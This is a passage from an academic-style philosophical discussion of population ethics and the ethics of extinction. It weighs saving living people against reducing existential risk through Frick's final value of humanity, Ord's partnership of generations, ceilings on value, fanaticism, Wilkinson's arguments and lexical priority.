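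The survey *Population Ethics* covers the main theories, whose implications for extinction depend on how good future lives would be. Suppose that the average lifetime welfare of everyone who has lived so far is 10, on a scale where any positive number represents a life worth living. The table covers only the lives that extinction would prevent, and compares a future in which people average 12 with one in which they average 8.

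| Theory | Extinction if later lives average 12 | Extinction if later lives average 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total: add up everyone's welfare | worse | worse |
| Average: take the mean across everyone who ever lives | worse | better |
| Critical level of 9: count only welfare above or below 9 | worse | better |
| Person-affecting: happy additional lives add nothing | no worse | no worse |

Variable-value theories resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Since so many people have already lived, these theories would probably have the same implications as the average view here.

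A deontologist who adds an impersonal reason therefore needs either a view on which any good life counts in favour of survival or some confidence that future lives will be very good. That confidence is harder to justify if some suffering has special weight. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) shows that plausible principles imply that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being elsewhere in a population could compensate for it. If so, and if the future will contain such suffering, the number of happy lives may not determine whether survival is better.

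In a December 2025 interview summarised by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen took arguments for welcoming extinction seriously but held that we should remain committed to humanity's survival. Someone who shares that commitment but distrusts the arithmetic might value humanity for its own sake instead.

### Whether the view requires people to have children

Chappell thinks good lives can give us a reason to create them without giving us a duty to have children. The worry that they would create such a duty rests, in Chappell's view, on the mistaken inference that if we have no duty to do something, there is nothing good about doing it. Few people think we must give everything we can to the global poor. The welfare of the poor still matters, but so large a sacrifice is too much to demand.

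He makes the same point about pregnancy, which is arguably more demanding than giving up a kidney, even before one considers raising the child. In his view, even people who would happily have children have no duty to do so, because individuals are sovereign over their bodies and central life projects. He compares a duty to procreate with a duty to have sex, which would be unacceptably intrusive even for someone who wanted to have sex anyway. A duty not to create a miserable child is much easier to accept because it normally imposes no comparable burden.

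This reply should appeal to deontologists, who already believe in prerogatives and rights over one's body. It also explains why preventing extinction could be a duty when having children is not, since a tax that pays for Programme B leaves people's reproductive choices alone. But the view also gives governments a reason to pay willing parents to have children. If *w* were one half and a grant could produce an additional good life for less than half the price of saving one, the grant would rank above the rescue, other things being equal. Appealing to bodily autonomy does not avoid this result, because nobody has to accept the grant. Anyone who finds the result implausible has a reason to choose a lower *w* or to doubt that we can add up impersonal reasons in this way.

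In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer rejects any view that requires us to create new people just because they would be happy, even if creating them would not intrude on anyone's body. He thinks it especially implausible that existing people must make huge sacrifices to ensure that the far future contains 10^40 happy people rather than 10^20. But he does not deny that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction.

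### Whether the discount is ad hoc

The two-part view discounts the happiness of people who might never exist, but discounting their misery would be much less plausible. Suppose we could spare Ann some harm only by letting a new person, Moe, come into existence, and his life would be so miserable that he would suffer more than Ann would have. If we discount Moe's interests because he need not exist, we may end up creating him. But discounting Ben's happiness and not Moe's misery could look arbitrary.

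Chappell defends the exception with a more general principle against actions we can predict we will have reason to regret. He suggests that a parent should not give her first child a benefit if she knows it will mean a greater loss for a second child she has not yet had. Once the second child exists, the parent will have reason to regret the choice. Similarly, if we discount Moe's misery and create him, he will be an actual person with full moral importance, and we will no longer have grounds for the discount. The principle therefore rules out discounting misery but not discounting happiness, since if we don't create Ben, there will be no Ben on whose behalf to regret it.

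This answers the charge for those who accept the principle about regret, but it also changes the formula by giving bad future lives a weight of 1 and good ones a weight of *w*. If *w* were 0.1, a future with ten good lives for every equally bad life would add nothing to the case for preventing extinction, and a future with a larger share of bad lives would count against it.

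## Valuing humanity's survival for its own sake

People can think humanity's end would be terrible without counting the future lives it would prevent. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal. The other, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. On this view, trying to sustain humanity is the appropriate response to its value.

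Frick compares humanity to natural wonders and great works of art. Our reason to preserve humanity is impersonal, in that we don't owe its preservation to anyone, and it concerns humanity as a whole, not each person who might exist. Deontologists can therefore object to extinction while accepting Frick's other claim, that our reasons to make people happy depend on their existing. In Parfit's example, everyone chooses a treatment that gives them a thousand years of life but leaves them childless. No child who might have been born has a complaint, but on Frick's view the last generation has let something valuable end.

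A reason to preserve humanity is not a reason to make it as numerous as possible. Similarly, a wildlife agency that values tigers has reason to stop them from dying out, but not necessarily to breed as many as the land can feed.

This depends on what makes humanity valuable. If humanity is valuable because people love one another, make discoveries and compose music, then the number of people would matter again, since more people would presumably do more of these things. Frick needs humanity to be valuable as the kind of thing that can do all this, in the way that a language is valuable. A language with 100 million speakers is not ten times as precious as one with 10 million. People who think that humanity's value is just the sum of what individuals enjoy and achieve will not accept the comparison.

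### Promoting, respecting and preserving

T. M. Scanlon's work on value offers one way to defend Frick's position. Hurka (2006) sets out Scanlon's argument and responds to it in *Value and Friendship*. Scanlon rejects what he calls the teleological view, which holds that only states of affairs have value and that the only appropriate response to value is to promote it, by creating more of it or preserving what exists. His main example is friendship. People who value friendship may try to make new friends, but above all they are loyal to the friends they have. Betraying one friend to gain several others would not show that someone valued friendship.

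By analogy, someone who values humanity would not let it be destroyed so that two similar species could evolve elsewhere. Mogensen likewise contrasts increasing the number of flourishing lives with conserving valuable things that already exist, an aim he associates with Frick and G. A. Cohen.

But respect alone may not be enough to support Programme B. Loyalty to a friend mostly rules out lying, cheating and neglect. Similarly, respect for humanity clearly rules out releasing a deadly pathogen, but it may not require a government to pay for asteroid detection. Frick also needs a reason to preserve humanity, just as a curator has a reason to protect a painting from fire as well as from her own carelessness.

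Hurka thinks the teleological view can explain Scanlon's example. He describes friendship as a set of appropriate attitudes, such as wanting a friend to be happy. A friend's happiness has more value from my point of view than a stranger's because of the history we share, and my concern for her happiness always has less value than the happiness itself. It follows that I should not sacrifice her happiness to create friendships among other people. Hurka allows that the teleological view may be false for other reasons.

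If Hurka is right, someone could hold that humanity's survival is a state of affairs to be promoted and still see no reason to increase the population. Frick's position on numbers therefore requires only that the value belong to humanity and not to each additional life, whether or not Scanlon is right in this dispute.

Hurka's appeal to shared history also suggests that our reason to preserve humanity may be partial, because humanity is ours. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour ending the species sooner. If so, Frick's reason would resemble a family's reason to keep its house more than a reason to save a great painting, which anyone could share.

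### How much survival would have to matter

Let *H* be the strength of the reason to preserve humanity, apart from the deaths that extinction involves, measured in lives saved. If we can multiply *H* by the change in risk, Programme B scores 8,000 + *H*/1,000,000 and Programme A scores 20,000. B scores higher only if *H* is more than 12 billion, which is one and a half times the number of people now alive.

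The threshold is the same whether 10^10 or 10^14 people would come after us. For those who count every future life equally, B is much better than A with 10^14 future lives, but with 10^10 it scores only 18,000 and is worse than A. Someone who values humanity for its own sake doesn't have to rely on population forecasts in this way but needs some other way to estimate *H*.

One way to do this is to compare catastrophes of different sizes. Killing 99% of humanity would mean 7.92 billion deaths. Extinction would add another 80 million deaths and the loss of humanity itself. Setiya believes most people think the step from peace to 99% dead is worse than the step from 99% to extinction. Anyone who thinks this must put *H* below 7.84 billion and should therefore choose Programme A. Thinking that the second step is worse puts *H* above 7.84 billion, but not necessarily above 12 billion, so even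 this judgement does not settle the choice.

Multiplying *H* by one in a million is also questionable. A curator who values a painting will install sprinklers, but she need not pay for every further reduction in the risk of fire. Preserving humanity might similarly require taking reasonable precautions, but not assigning a fixed value to each small change in risk. If so, a government that already takes serious precautions might have little further reason to fund Programme B.

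The length of humanity's future may matter even if the number of people who live in it does not. A future with 10^10 lives could be short, or it could be long with few people alive at a time. The table compares both possibilities with the future of 10^14 lives by number of lives, number of centuries and survival alone. The short future's score is set at 1.

| Future | Counting lives | Counting centuries | Counting survival only |
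|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people per century, for 1 century | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million people per century, for 10,000 centuries | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 billion people per century, for 10,000 centuries | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Frick is concerned with humanity's long-term survival, so he presumably would not be satisfied with one more century. But if every century counts equally, large numbers matter again, this time as numbers of centuries. B would then be better than A in either of the longer futures if a century of human existence mattered more than saving 1.2 million lives. To avoid this, one would have to say that later centuries add less value than earlier ones, or that the value of survival has an upper limit.

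### The partnership of generations

Toby Ord gives a different reason for humanity to continue, based on what earlier generations did for us. In *The Precipice*, he draws on Edmund Burke, who in 1790 described society as a partnership among the living, the dead and people not yet born. Burke was defending inherited institutions against revolution, but Ord extends the idea to humanity as a whole. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* describes this partnership as a shared effort to build up art, culture, wealth, science and technology. On this view, a generation that allowed an existential catastrophe would fail in its duty to all the generations before it.

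This would be a directed duty, since we would owe it to the dead, who at least existed once and had wishes. It therefore suits a theory of rights better than Frick's argument does. Ord also mentions a duty to pay forward what we received, and the loss of everything we might want to preserve from the past, including every poem and cultural tradition. The concern about loss is closer to Frick's reason, because one can care about a poem without owing anything to the poet.

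In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong past people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. On their account, someone who makes a sacrifice for another person's good entrusts that person with getting as much value from it as possible.

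Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice means. If a mother goes hungry so that her children can eat, and they grow up healthy, she has arguably achieved all she wanted, however long humanity lasts. Finneron-Burns also argues that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that existing is a benefit, and an important one. This second objection is serious for anyone who hopes to avoid counting lives, because if getting the most from past sacrifices means giving the benefit of existence to as many people as possible, the debt to the dead depends on the same disputed value as the argument from future lives.

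A version of the duty that requires only that the shared project continue avoids this problem, but we still have to decide how much weight to give it. About 100 billion people have lived before us. If we generously assume that extinction would wrong all of them and that we can add up their complaints, Programme B would prevent 100,000 such wrongs in expectation. It would be better than Programme A only if each wrong counted for more than 12% as much as a living person's death. That seems high for a wrong to someone who died long ago and may never have thought about the distant future. As with Frick's reason, the result does not depend on how many people come after us.

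In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord adds an argument from virtue. A typical species lasts about a million years, and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so it is roughly an adolescent. By his estimate, planning only a couple of election cycles ahead is like a teenager thinking only about the next eight hours. The comparison makes humanity look reckless, but a teenager should be prudent because he will live the later life himself. Humanity could be imprudent in the same sense only if it had interests of its own beyond those of its members.

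### Important, but not a priority

These arguments may show only that preventing extinction is one important concern among many. A government has reasons to honour the dead and preserve humanity, but it also has reasons to cure diseases, keep its treaties and protect its citizens from violence. A mild preference for clean rivers does not make someone an environmentalist. Similarly, someone who thinks preventing extinction is about as important as nine other concerns, and works on those nine instead, is not a longtermist.

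Giving humanity's survival a high value makes only a modest difference compared with counting every future life. Counting only people now alive, B beats A if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 in a million, since it then saves more than 20,000 of them. If humanity's survival is worth another 5 billion lives, the required reduction falls to about 1.5 in a million. If 10^14 future lives each count fully, it falls to about two in ten billion.

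Defenders of these reasons can reply that a concern need not outweigh all the others to deserve priority. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord tells William MacAskill that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and that arguments from tiny probabilities and 10^53 future people can feel like a trick. If his estimate is even roughly right, and if modest spending could greatly reduce the risk, someone who gives humanity's survival only moderate weight should make it a priority. This reply would be much weaker if the risk were very small, or if no affordable measure would reduce it much.

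Even then, this would not establish strong longtermism as Greaves and MacAskill define it, which requires much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. A fixed value for humanity's survival does not imply this difference, and a debt to the dead is not a benefit to anyone in the far future. Moderate longtermism requires less, so it is easier to establish. Ord does not rely only on the past, and says in the podcast that what really motivates him is how good the future could be.

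### Small populations and successors

If only humanity's survival matters, a small population might be enough. Shulman and Thornley discuss a refuge that few cost-benefit analyses would justify. On Frick's view, it could be an excellent investment because it might save humanity even if almost everyone died. But the same reasoning gives us no grounds to object to a permanent population of 10,000, provided it is secure. Anyone who thinks such a future would lose most of what matters must appeal to something besides survival.

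What counts as humanity's survival depends on what "humanity" means. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the concept, suggests that most people, when pressed, do not think humanity is just all living humans, and notes that Frick leaves open what its survival would involve. If humanity includes its science, art and institutions, 10,000 people may be too few to sustain it. Ord's partnership requires even more. A few thousand foragers who could never rebuild civilization would keep the species alive without continuing the project that earlier generations left to us.

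The same question arises about non-human successors. Ord points out that our descendants will not remain *Homo sapiens* indefinitely unless they go to great lengths to prevent evolution or genetic engineering from changing them. He therefore refers to "humanity or our rightful heirs" and allows that the heirs could be digital if they could fulfil humanity's potential. He also warns that artificial intelligence would more likely pursue some trivial purpose, and that we have little idea how to create machines with feelings and moral status.

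Frick's reason may be harder to satisfy. If humanity resembles a great painting, replacing it with something better would neither preserve it nor make up for its loss. Gradual change is easier to accept, since a language can survive a thousand years of changes to its grammar and vocabulary. The difference matters in the case that *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) considers, where a machine whose values conflict with ours causes human extinction. People who think extinction can be bad only because of how it happens would condemn the deaths, while Frick could also condemn the loss of humanity. If the machines went on to build a flourishing civilization, someone who cared only about the quantity of good lives might think this more than made up for the loss. On Frick's view it would still be a loss, unless the machines were somehow a continuation of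 humanity.

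## How much weight on future lives is enough to decide a choice

Deontologists who accept an impersonal reason to create good lives might hope to limit its influence by giving it a low weight. We can use the two-programme case to work out how low the weight would have to be. Programme A scores 20,000. Programme B scores 8,000 + 100,000,000*w*, where *w* is the weight of creating a new life compared with saving an existing person. B scores higher if 100,000,000*w* is more than 12,000, which means *w* is more than 0.00012.

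Even a very heavy discount leaves *w* above this value. Someone who thinks that saving a living person matters 8,000 times as much as making a new good life possible should still choose B, which then scores 20,500. To prefer A, they would have to think it matters more than 8,300 times as much.

### How the critical weight changes

The critical weight falls in proportion as the expected number of future lives grows, and rises if B does less to reduce the risk.

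| Expected future lives | Critical *w* if B cuts the risk by one in a million | Critical *w* if B cuts the risk by one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^10 | 0.2 | above 1, so A wins |
| 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 0.2 |
| 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-5 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^-14 | 2 × 10^-11 |

The two largest figures are the low and main estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use. The low one corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system and 10^27 of them live there. Such averages depend mostly on a few possibilities with very large populations. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 lives to the expected number, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it.

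In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues that longtermists often overstate the value of reducing risk. One mistake he describes is ignoring background risk, the dangers that remain after we have dealt with the present one. Suppose humanity avoids extinction now but faces a one-in-six risk of it in every later century. It would then last about six more centuries on average. At 10 billion lives per century, that makes 60 billion future lives, as in the first row, so someone who gives new lives a tenth of the weight of existing ones should choose A. The critical weight is therefore tiny only if there is some chance that humanity will become much safer, but that chance can be small if the safer future would be vast.

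Doubt about whether future lives matter may not help A much either. If someone is 99% confident that *w* is 0 and 1% confident that it is 1, the average is 0.01, which is more than 80 times the critical value for 10^14 lives. Averaging over moral theories is controversial, though, partly because an unlikely theory with high stakes can then determine the choice.

Many people think that no number of extra babies could make up for leaving a child to drown. No fixed positive weight fits this judgement, because enough new lives will always outweigh one rescue. People who hold this view could set *w* at zero, rank the claims of living people strictly above impersonal reasons, or limit how strong impersonal reasons can become.

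### A ceiling on the value of future lives

Suppose all future lives together can count for at most as much as saving *K* living people. Each future life might count in full until the total reaches *K*, or each additional life might count for less as the total approaches *K*. If the future is long enough for the total to reach *K*, B scores 8,000 + *K*/1,000,000 and beats A only if *K* is more than 12 billion. This is the same threshold as for the value of humanity's survival, because a total that is sure to reach *K* works like a fixed sum.

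Now suppose that B lowers the risk of extinction by only one in a billion. It then saves 8 living people in expectation, and *K* must be about 20 trillion, or 2,500 times the living population, for B to be the better choice. Someone who sets *K* at 20 billion therefore chooses B in the original case, where B scores 28,000, and A in this one, where B scores 28. Without a ceiling, even this weaker version of B could be worth a trillion rescues, if there were 10^24 future lives with a weight of one in a thousand.

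A ceiling matters much less when the reduction in risk is large. If B lowered the risk by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 living people, four times as many as A, and would be the better choice even if *K* were zero.

The expected number of future lives also matters less under a ceiling. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way can add at most 0.01% of *K*, which is 2 million if *K* is 20 billion. The chance that humanity lasts long enough to reach the ceiling matters much more. If that chance is only one half, and shorter futures are worth nothing, *K* must exceed 24 billion for the original version of B to be the better choice.

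A good level for the ceiling is hard to find. At 10 billion lives per century, a ceiling of 20 billion is reached in two centuries if each life counts in full, which leaves no reason to prefer that humanity last 10,000 centuries instead of two. With a weight of 0.01 on each life, the ceiling is reached in 200 centuries. Raising the ceiling to 20 trillion would also delay reaching it, but the original version of B would then be worth about 20 million rescues, a thousand times as many as A. A ceiling low enough to protect the claims of living people may therefore make us indifferent to most of the future.

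Bad lives create another difficulty. Suppose that *K* limits only the value of good lives, and that one future life in a thousand is as bad as the others are good. A future of 10^14 lives would then contain 100 billion bad ones, which would count for five times as much as all the good ones could under a ceiling of 20 billion, so preventing extinction would make things worse. Limiting how much bad lives can count would avoid this result, but then, once there was enough misery in the future, we would have no reason to prevent a billion more miserable lives.

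### Whose lives count towards the ceiling

Suppose the ceiling applies to everyone who ever lives and is 125 billion. About 100 billion people lived before us and 8 billion are alive now, which leaves 17 billion for the future, so B beats A. Historians then discover that 10 billion more people lived in ancient times than anyone thought. That leaves only 7 billion for the future, so the government should switch to A, although the discovery doesn't change what either programme would achieve. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, calls this kind of problem the Egyptology Objection. It seems absurd that research on ancient Egypt should affect which of two present policies is better when neither affects the ancient Egyptians.

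Some facts about distant people may matter, since humanity's survival might be more important if we are the only civilization in the universe than if there are millions of others. But this consideration concerns only how rare civilizations are, so it gives a government no reason to check the population of ancient Thebes before funding asteroid detection.

The ceiling could instead apply only to lives still to come, but then it resets with each generation. Suppose that *K* is 20 billion, that each life counts in full up to that ceiling, and that we could gain a trivial benefit by doing something that would make everyone infertile in 300 years. The lives lived after ours will have reached the ceiling by then, so we have no impersonal reason not to do it. But the people alive then would count up to 20 billion lives after their own, so they would regard the loss as enormous. We would be giving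 those same lives no weight just because we started counting earlier.

Even in this version, future people whom our choice doesn't affect can change what we should do. If 20 billion people will live on a distant planet whatever we do, they already reach the ceiling, which leaves no reason to keep humanity going here. One could exclude them by counting only the lives that a decision might create or prevent, but the result would then depend on how we divide up our decisions. A single decision with 40 billion lives at stake would count as 20 billion, while two decisions with 20 billion each would count as 40 billion.

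### Large background populations

Unaffected people matter on many theories that do not value a world by adding up a separate contribution from each life. The simplest of these non-additive theories is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare. It seems to offer a way to resist longtermism, because adding happy people cannot raise the average without limit. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that this resistance may largely disappear once we include the "background population", the people and other creatures who exist whatever we choose.

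In one of their examples, 10 billion people each have a welfare level of 1. We can raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people at 1.5. Average utilitarians prefer the first option however many people we could create, because it gives an average of 2, while the second always gives less than 1.5. If there are also a trillion people at level 1 whom neither option affects, raising the 10 billion lifts the average only to about 1.0099, and creating 21 billion new people would lift it slightly more.

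Adding a person changes the average by the difference between that person's welfare and the existing average, divided by the new population size. When the background population is vast, each new person hardly changes the divisor, so each adds nearly the same amount. Average utilitarianism then ranks outcomes almost the same way as a critical-level theory whose critical level is the background population's average welfare. In the example, each new person is 0.5 above that level, so about 20 billion of them match the 10 billion units of welfare that existing people could gain.

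Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for variable-value theories and several egalitarian ones. How large the background population has to be depends on the options. They argue that the real background population, which includes past people and animals and perhaps distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. It may also be orders of magnitude larger than the population of the region of the universe we could ever affect.

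This does not show that survival is better, since people whose lives are worse than the average still count against survival. If the trillion people in the example had an average welfare of 1.6, each person we created at 1.5 would make the outcome worse.

The result also applies less directly to a deontologist who counts the claims of living people separately. A vast background population makes any change in average welfare small, but it does not weaken anyone's claim to be rescued. If this deontologist's impersonal reason is to raise average welfare, that reason may become too weak to matter. To avoid this, she would have to say how large an increase in the average is worth one life.

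### The price of refusing tiny chances

People may still accept a ceiling despite these problems if they think the alternative is worse. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody. If the gamble created people instead of saving them, and each new life had a weight of only 0.01, it would still score ten times as high as the certain rescue. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it recommends such gambles no matter how unlikely they are to succeed, as long as the prize is large enough.

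Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of avoiding fanaticism has a serious drawback. Suppose we can either save a million people for certain or take a 99% chance of saving 10 million. Each further option multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of people by ten. Each step looks like an improvement, since it offers ten times the benefit for a slightly lower chance of success. But after 1,375 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million.

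Transitivity is the principle that if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Anyone who accepts transitivity and every step must prefer the last gamble to saving a million people for certain. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this implication reckless. The alternatives are to reject transitivity or to refuse some step however large the prize, and they call theories that allow such a refusal timid. Francis, in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, gives the everyday example of someone who runs out of toilet paper because walking to the shops involves a small risk of being hit by a car.

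Anyone who puts a ceiling on value has to be timid, sometimes rejecting a slightly lower chance of a far larger future. If the ceiling *K* is 20 billion and each life counts in full, a 99% chance of a future with 20 billion good lives is better than a 98.9% chance of one with 10^24. Greaves and MacAskill report two further problems that Beckstead and Thomas find with timidity. In some cases it requires implausibly extreme risk aversion, and it makes the ranking of our options depend on parts of the world that have no causal connection with them.

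The second of these costs may be hard for anyone to avoid entirely. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Beckstead and Thomas's argument about this dependence, along with a related one by Wilkinson. As Wilkinson notes, Russell found that a fully general ban on letting unaffected events matter conflicts with transitivity and another plausible principle, stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, one option is at least as good as another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level. Wilkinson therefore limits the ban to unaffected events whose value is statistically independent of our options. A ceiling on everyone who ever lives could still violate this weaker ban, because it lets historical populations matter.

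Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the weakest points in their case for strong longtermism, alongside the cost-effectiveness figures and the difficulty of foreseeing distant effects. They tentatively conclude that it does not defeat the argument, partly because the chances of success are not so small for a whole society. For example, they estimate a chance of one in 100,000 for $1 billion of spending on AI safety.

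Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about individuals. If benefits are proportional to spending, a $10,000 donation would lower existential risk by about one in ten billion. Everyday choices give little guidance about probabilities this small. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive might reduce the risk of death by one in a billion, but that may not be why people wear one. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust the judgement about society and distrust our intuitions about very small probabilities.

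A ceiling on value does not explain why the individual case should be different. Spending the $1 billion on bednets would save 250,000 people, while spending it on AI safety would save 80,000 living people in expectation if the catastrophe is extinction. AI safety is the better choice if *K* is more than 17 billion. For the $10,000 donation, the figures are 2.5 and 0.8, and the threshold for *K* is the same. The ceiling limits how much value is at stake, so it favors the same option for donors and governments when costs and benefits shrink in proportion.

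A rule that ignored all chances below one in a billion would treat the two cases differently, since under it the donor should buy bednets. But if 100,000 donors each followed the rule, they would together turn down the one-in-100,000 reduction that the government has good reason to buy.

### Rejecting longtermism whatever the facts

Wilkinson argues that to reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, critics must deny that a chance of one in a thousand or less of improving the far future could ever be better than a certain benefit for everyone alive now. Such a rejection has to hold however large the future may be and however promising our ways of improving it. Wilkinson assumes that improving the future also changes who lives in it. He makes claims about which prospects are better, but not about what we ought to do.

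He first removes the risk. In the table, 1 stands for a great life, 0 for an okay life that is still worth living, and a dash for someone who never exists. Only Mia is alive now.

| | Mia | Omar | Lena | Ravi | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Help the future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Rearranged outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

The rearranged outcome has the same pattern of welfare as helping the future, with two great lives and one okay life. If it makes no difference who has which life, the two outcomes are equally good. The rearranged outcome is better than helping the present, because it contains the same people and is better for Omar and worse for nobody. By transitivity, helping the future is better than helping the present.

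Critics are most likely to reject the assumption that it makes no difference who has which life. Wilkinson therefore gives another argument that replaces it with a weaker assumption, that we can always compare two outcomes containing the same number of people. Those who think that replacing some people with others makes outcomes incommensurable can reject the weaker assumption too. But they would then have to say that a future full of great lives need not be better than one where the same number of different people have merely okay lives.

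Wilkinson reintroduces the risk in several ways. One uses a sequence like Beckstead and Thomas's, in which critics who stop before the chance falls to one in a thousand must be timid. Another starts from the prospects of each future person. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic life, with an okay life otherwise, has a higher expected value than a certain great life if the fantastic life is more than a thousand times as far above an okay life as the great life is. If each person should prefer the gamble, and it affects nobody alive now, the gamble seems better overall. Critics can reply that a cautious person might reasonably prefer the certain great life. Wilkinson shows that a version of the argument still works if people are averse to risk, unless they are so timid in their own choices that they may refuse an arbitrarily better life to avoid a minute increase in risk.

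His third argument uses the weaker ban on letting unaffected events matter. Suppose we are extremely uncertain how much value the rest of the universe contains, and future people outnumber present people by at least 1,001 to one. For a suitable spread of this background value, the small chance of a great future is more likely than a certain benefit for present people to bring total value up to any given level, so it is better by stochastic dominance. If the background should not affect the choice, the small chance must also be better without it.

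Wilkinson concludes that anyone who rejects longtermism should do so on factual grounds, such as doubts about how long humanity will last or how much we can influence its future. A one-in-six risk of extinction in every century would be one such ground, and a deontologist could appeal to it without adopting a ceiling or changing the value of *w*.

Wilkinson extends most of his results to futures that are both better and more populous by adding a principle called Benign Excellent Addition. Roughly, if a change would improve an outcome, making that change and also adding one extremely well-off person cannot leave the outcome worse than it was. But in these comparisons some future people exist under both options, whereas Programme B concerns the difference between a populated future and an empty one. People who think that outcomes with and without an additional happy person are incommensurable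 can also reject the principle. For them, Wilkinson's arguments give more support to improving the future than to preventing extinction.

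## Ranking impersonal reasons below rights and personal claims

A deontologist could let every future life count, without a ceiling on their combined weight, but rank reasons based on those lives below reasons of another kind. The higher-ranked reasons would then have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of the lower-ranked reasons could outweigh them. The lower-ranked reasons would matter only when the higher-ranked ones were tied. John Rawls coined the term, which refers to alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

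"Rights come before future lives" could mean that nobody may violate a side constraint for the sake of future lives, or that every claim of an existing person, including a claim to be rescued, takes priority over future lives. Nearly all deontologists accept some version of the first view, which is compatible with most of longtermism, whereas the second rules out nearly all of it.

### Below side constraints only

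If only constraints rank above impersonal reasons, we discard any option that violates a constraint and count future lives when choosing among the rest. Programmes A and B both remain, and B is better if a new life has more than the critical weight of 0.00012.

Constraints rule out few options in most choices about giving, careers and public spending. Someone deciding between a malaria charity and a pandemic charity, for example, does not usually have to kill, steal or lie to support either. Special obligations rule out a few more options, and the choice among the rest depends on future lives. A government that has promised bednets to another country should deliver them first, but future lives would still be the main consideration in spending the rest of its budget.

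The result is different if living people have a right to be rescued, because A satisfies 20,000 such rights and B only 8,000. To protect the people whom only A would save, a deontologist has to rank claims to be helped, as well as rights not to be harmed, above future lives.

### Below every personal claim

We then compare options by the number of living people they save and consider future lives only to break a tie. A is better than B because it saves 20,000 living people, while B saves 8,000. A would still be better if 10^24 people could come after us, or if it saved only 8,001 people.

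If B lowered the risk of extinction by exactly 2.5 in a million, it would save as many living people as A, and future lives would break the tie in B's favour. With any larger reduction, B would be better even without counting future lives. A deontologist who accepts this ranking can still support a great deal of work to reduce extinction risk, but almost always for the sake of people alive now.

Philosophers usually illustrate lexical priority with a trivial lower-ranked reason, such as curing mild headaches, which many people think could never outweigh saving a life. In this ranking, the lower-ranked reason is the existence of everyone who would come after us. Suppose a drug would save one more living person but make everyone infertile, and nobody alive wants children. The ranking favours using the drug, even though humanity would end with the present generation. Someone who would let a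 billion people have headaches to save a life could still reasonably refuse to use the drug.

### Why uncertainty makes the ranking unstable

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what such rankings imply when we are unsure whether the higher-ranked reason applies. One of his examples uses Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor can either relieve poverty or fund an art school that might produce a masterpiece. If any chance of a masterpiece outranks relieving poverty, the donor should fund the school. But training and paying almost anyone to make art has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so art could absorb all charitable donations. If the masterpiece must instead be certain, masterpieces will never affect the donor's choice, because no donation is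 certain to produce one.

The same problem arises when we replace masterpieces with the claims of living people. Suppose a government is choosing between two sites for a refuge. Both would protect living people equally well in a catastrophe, but the soil at the northern site would stay fertile for longer, which raises by one in 10,000 the chance that humanity continues after everyone now alive has died. The southern site needs fewer truck deliveries, which lowers the chance of a fatal crash by one in a million. If any chance of saving a living person takes priority over future lives, the government should build in the south. Future lives could then decide a choice only when the options are exactly equal for living people, which is rare because almost every option slightly changes someone's chance of harm.

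If personal claims outrank impersonal reasons only when help is certain, the ranking has the opposite defect, because future lives would decide nearly every choice. Programme A is certain to save 20,000 people only because the example stipulates it. No real programme is certain to save anyone, since bednets may tear or arrive late.

A threshold between these extremes is also a problem, because what one should do then depends on whether choices are considered separately or together. In Huemer's example, a donor has $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000 to continue working. Each has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Each grant is a mistake when considered separately, because the money would do more good for the poor, but the artists' combined chance exceeds the threshold, so the donor should make both grants. Similarly, suppose that a chance of saving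 a living person takes priority only if it is above 1%. Two safety inspections that each have a 0.9% chance of saving someone would together have a chance of about 1.8%. A parliament should then fund the inspections if it votes on them as a package, but spend the money on future lives if it votes on them separately.

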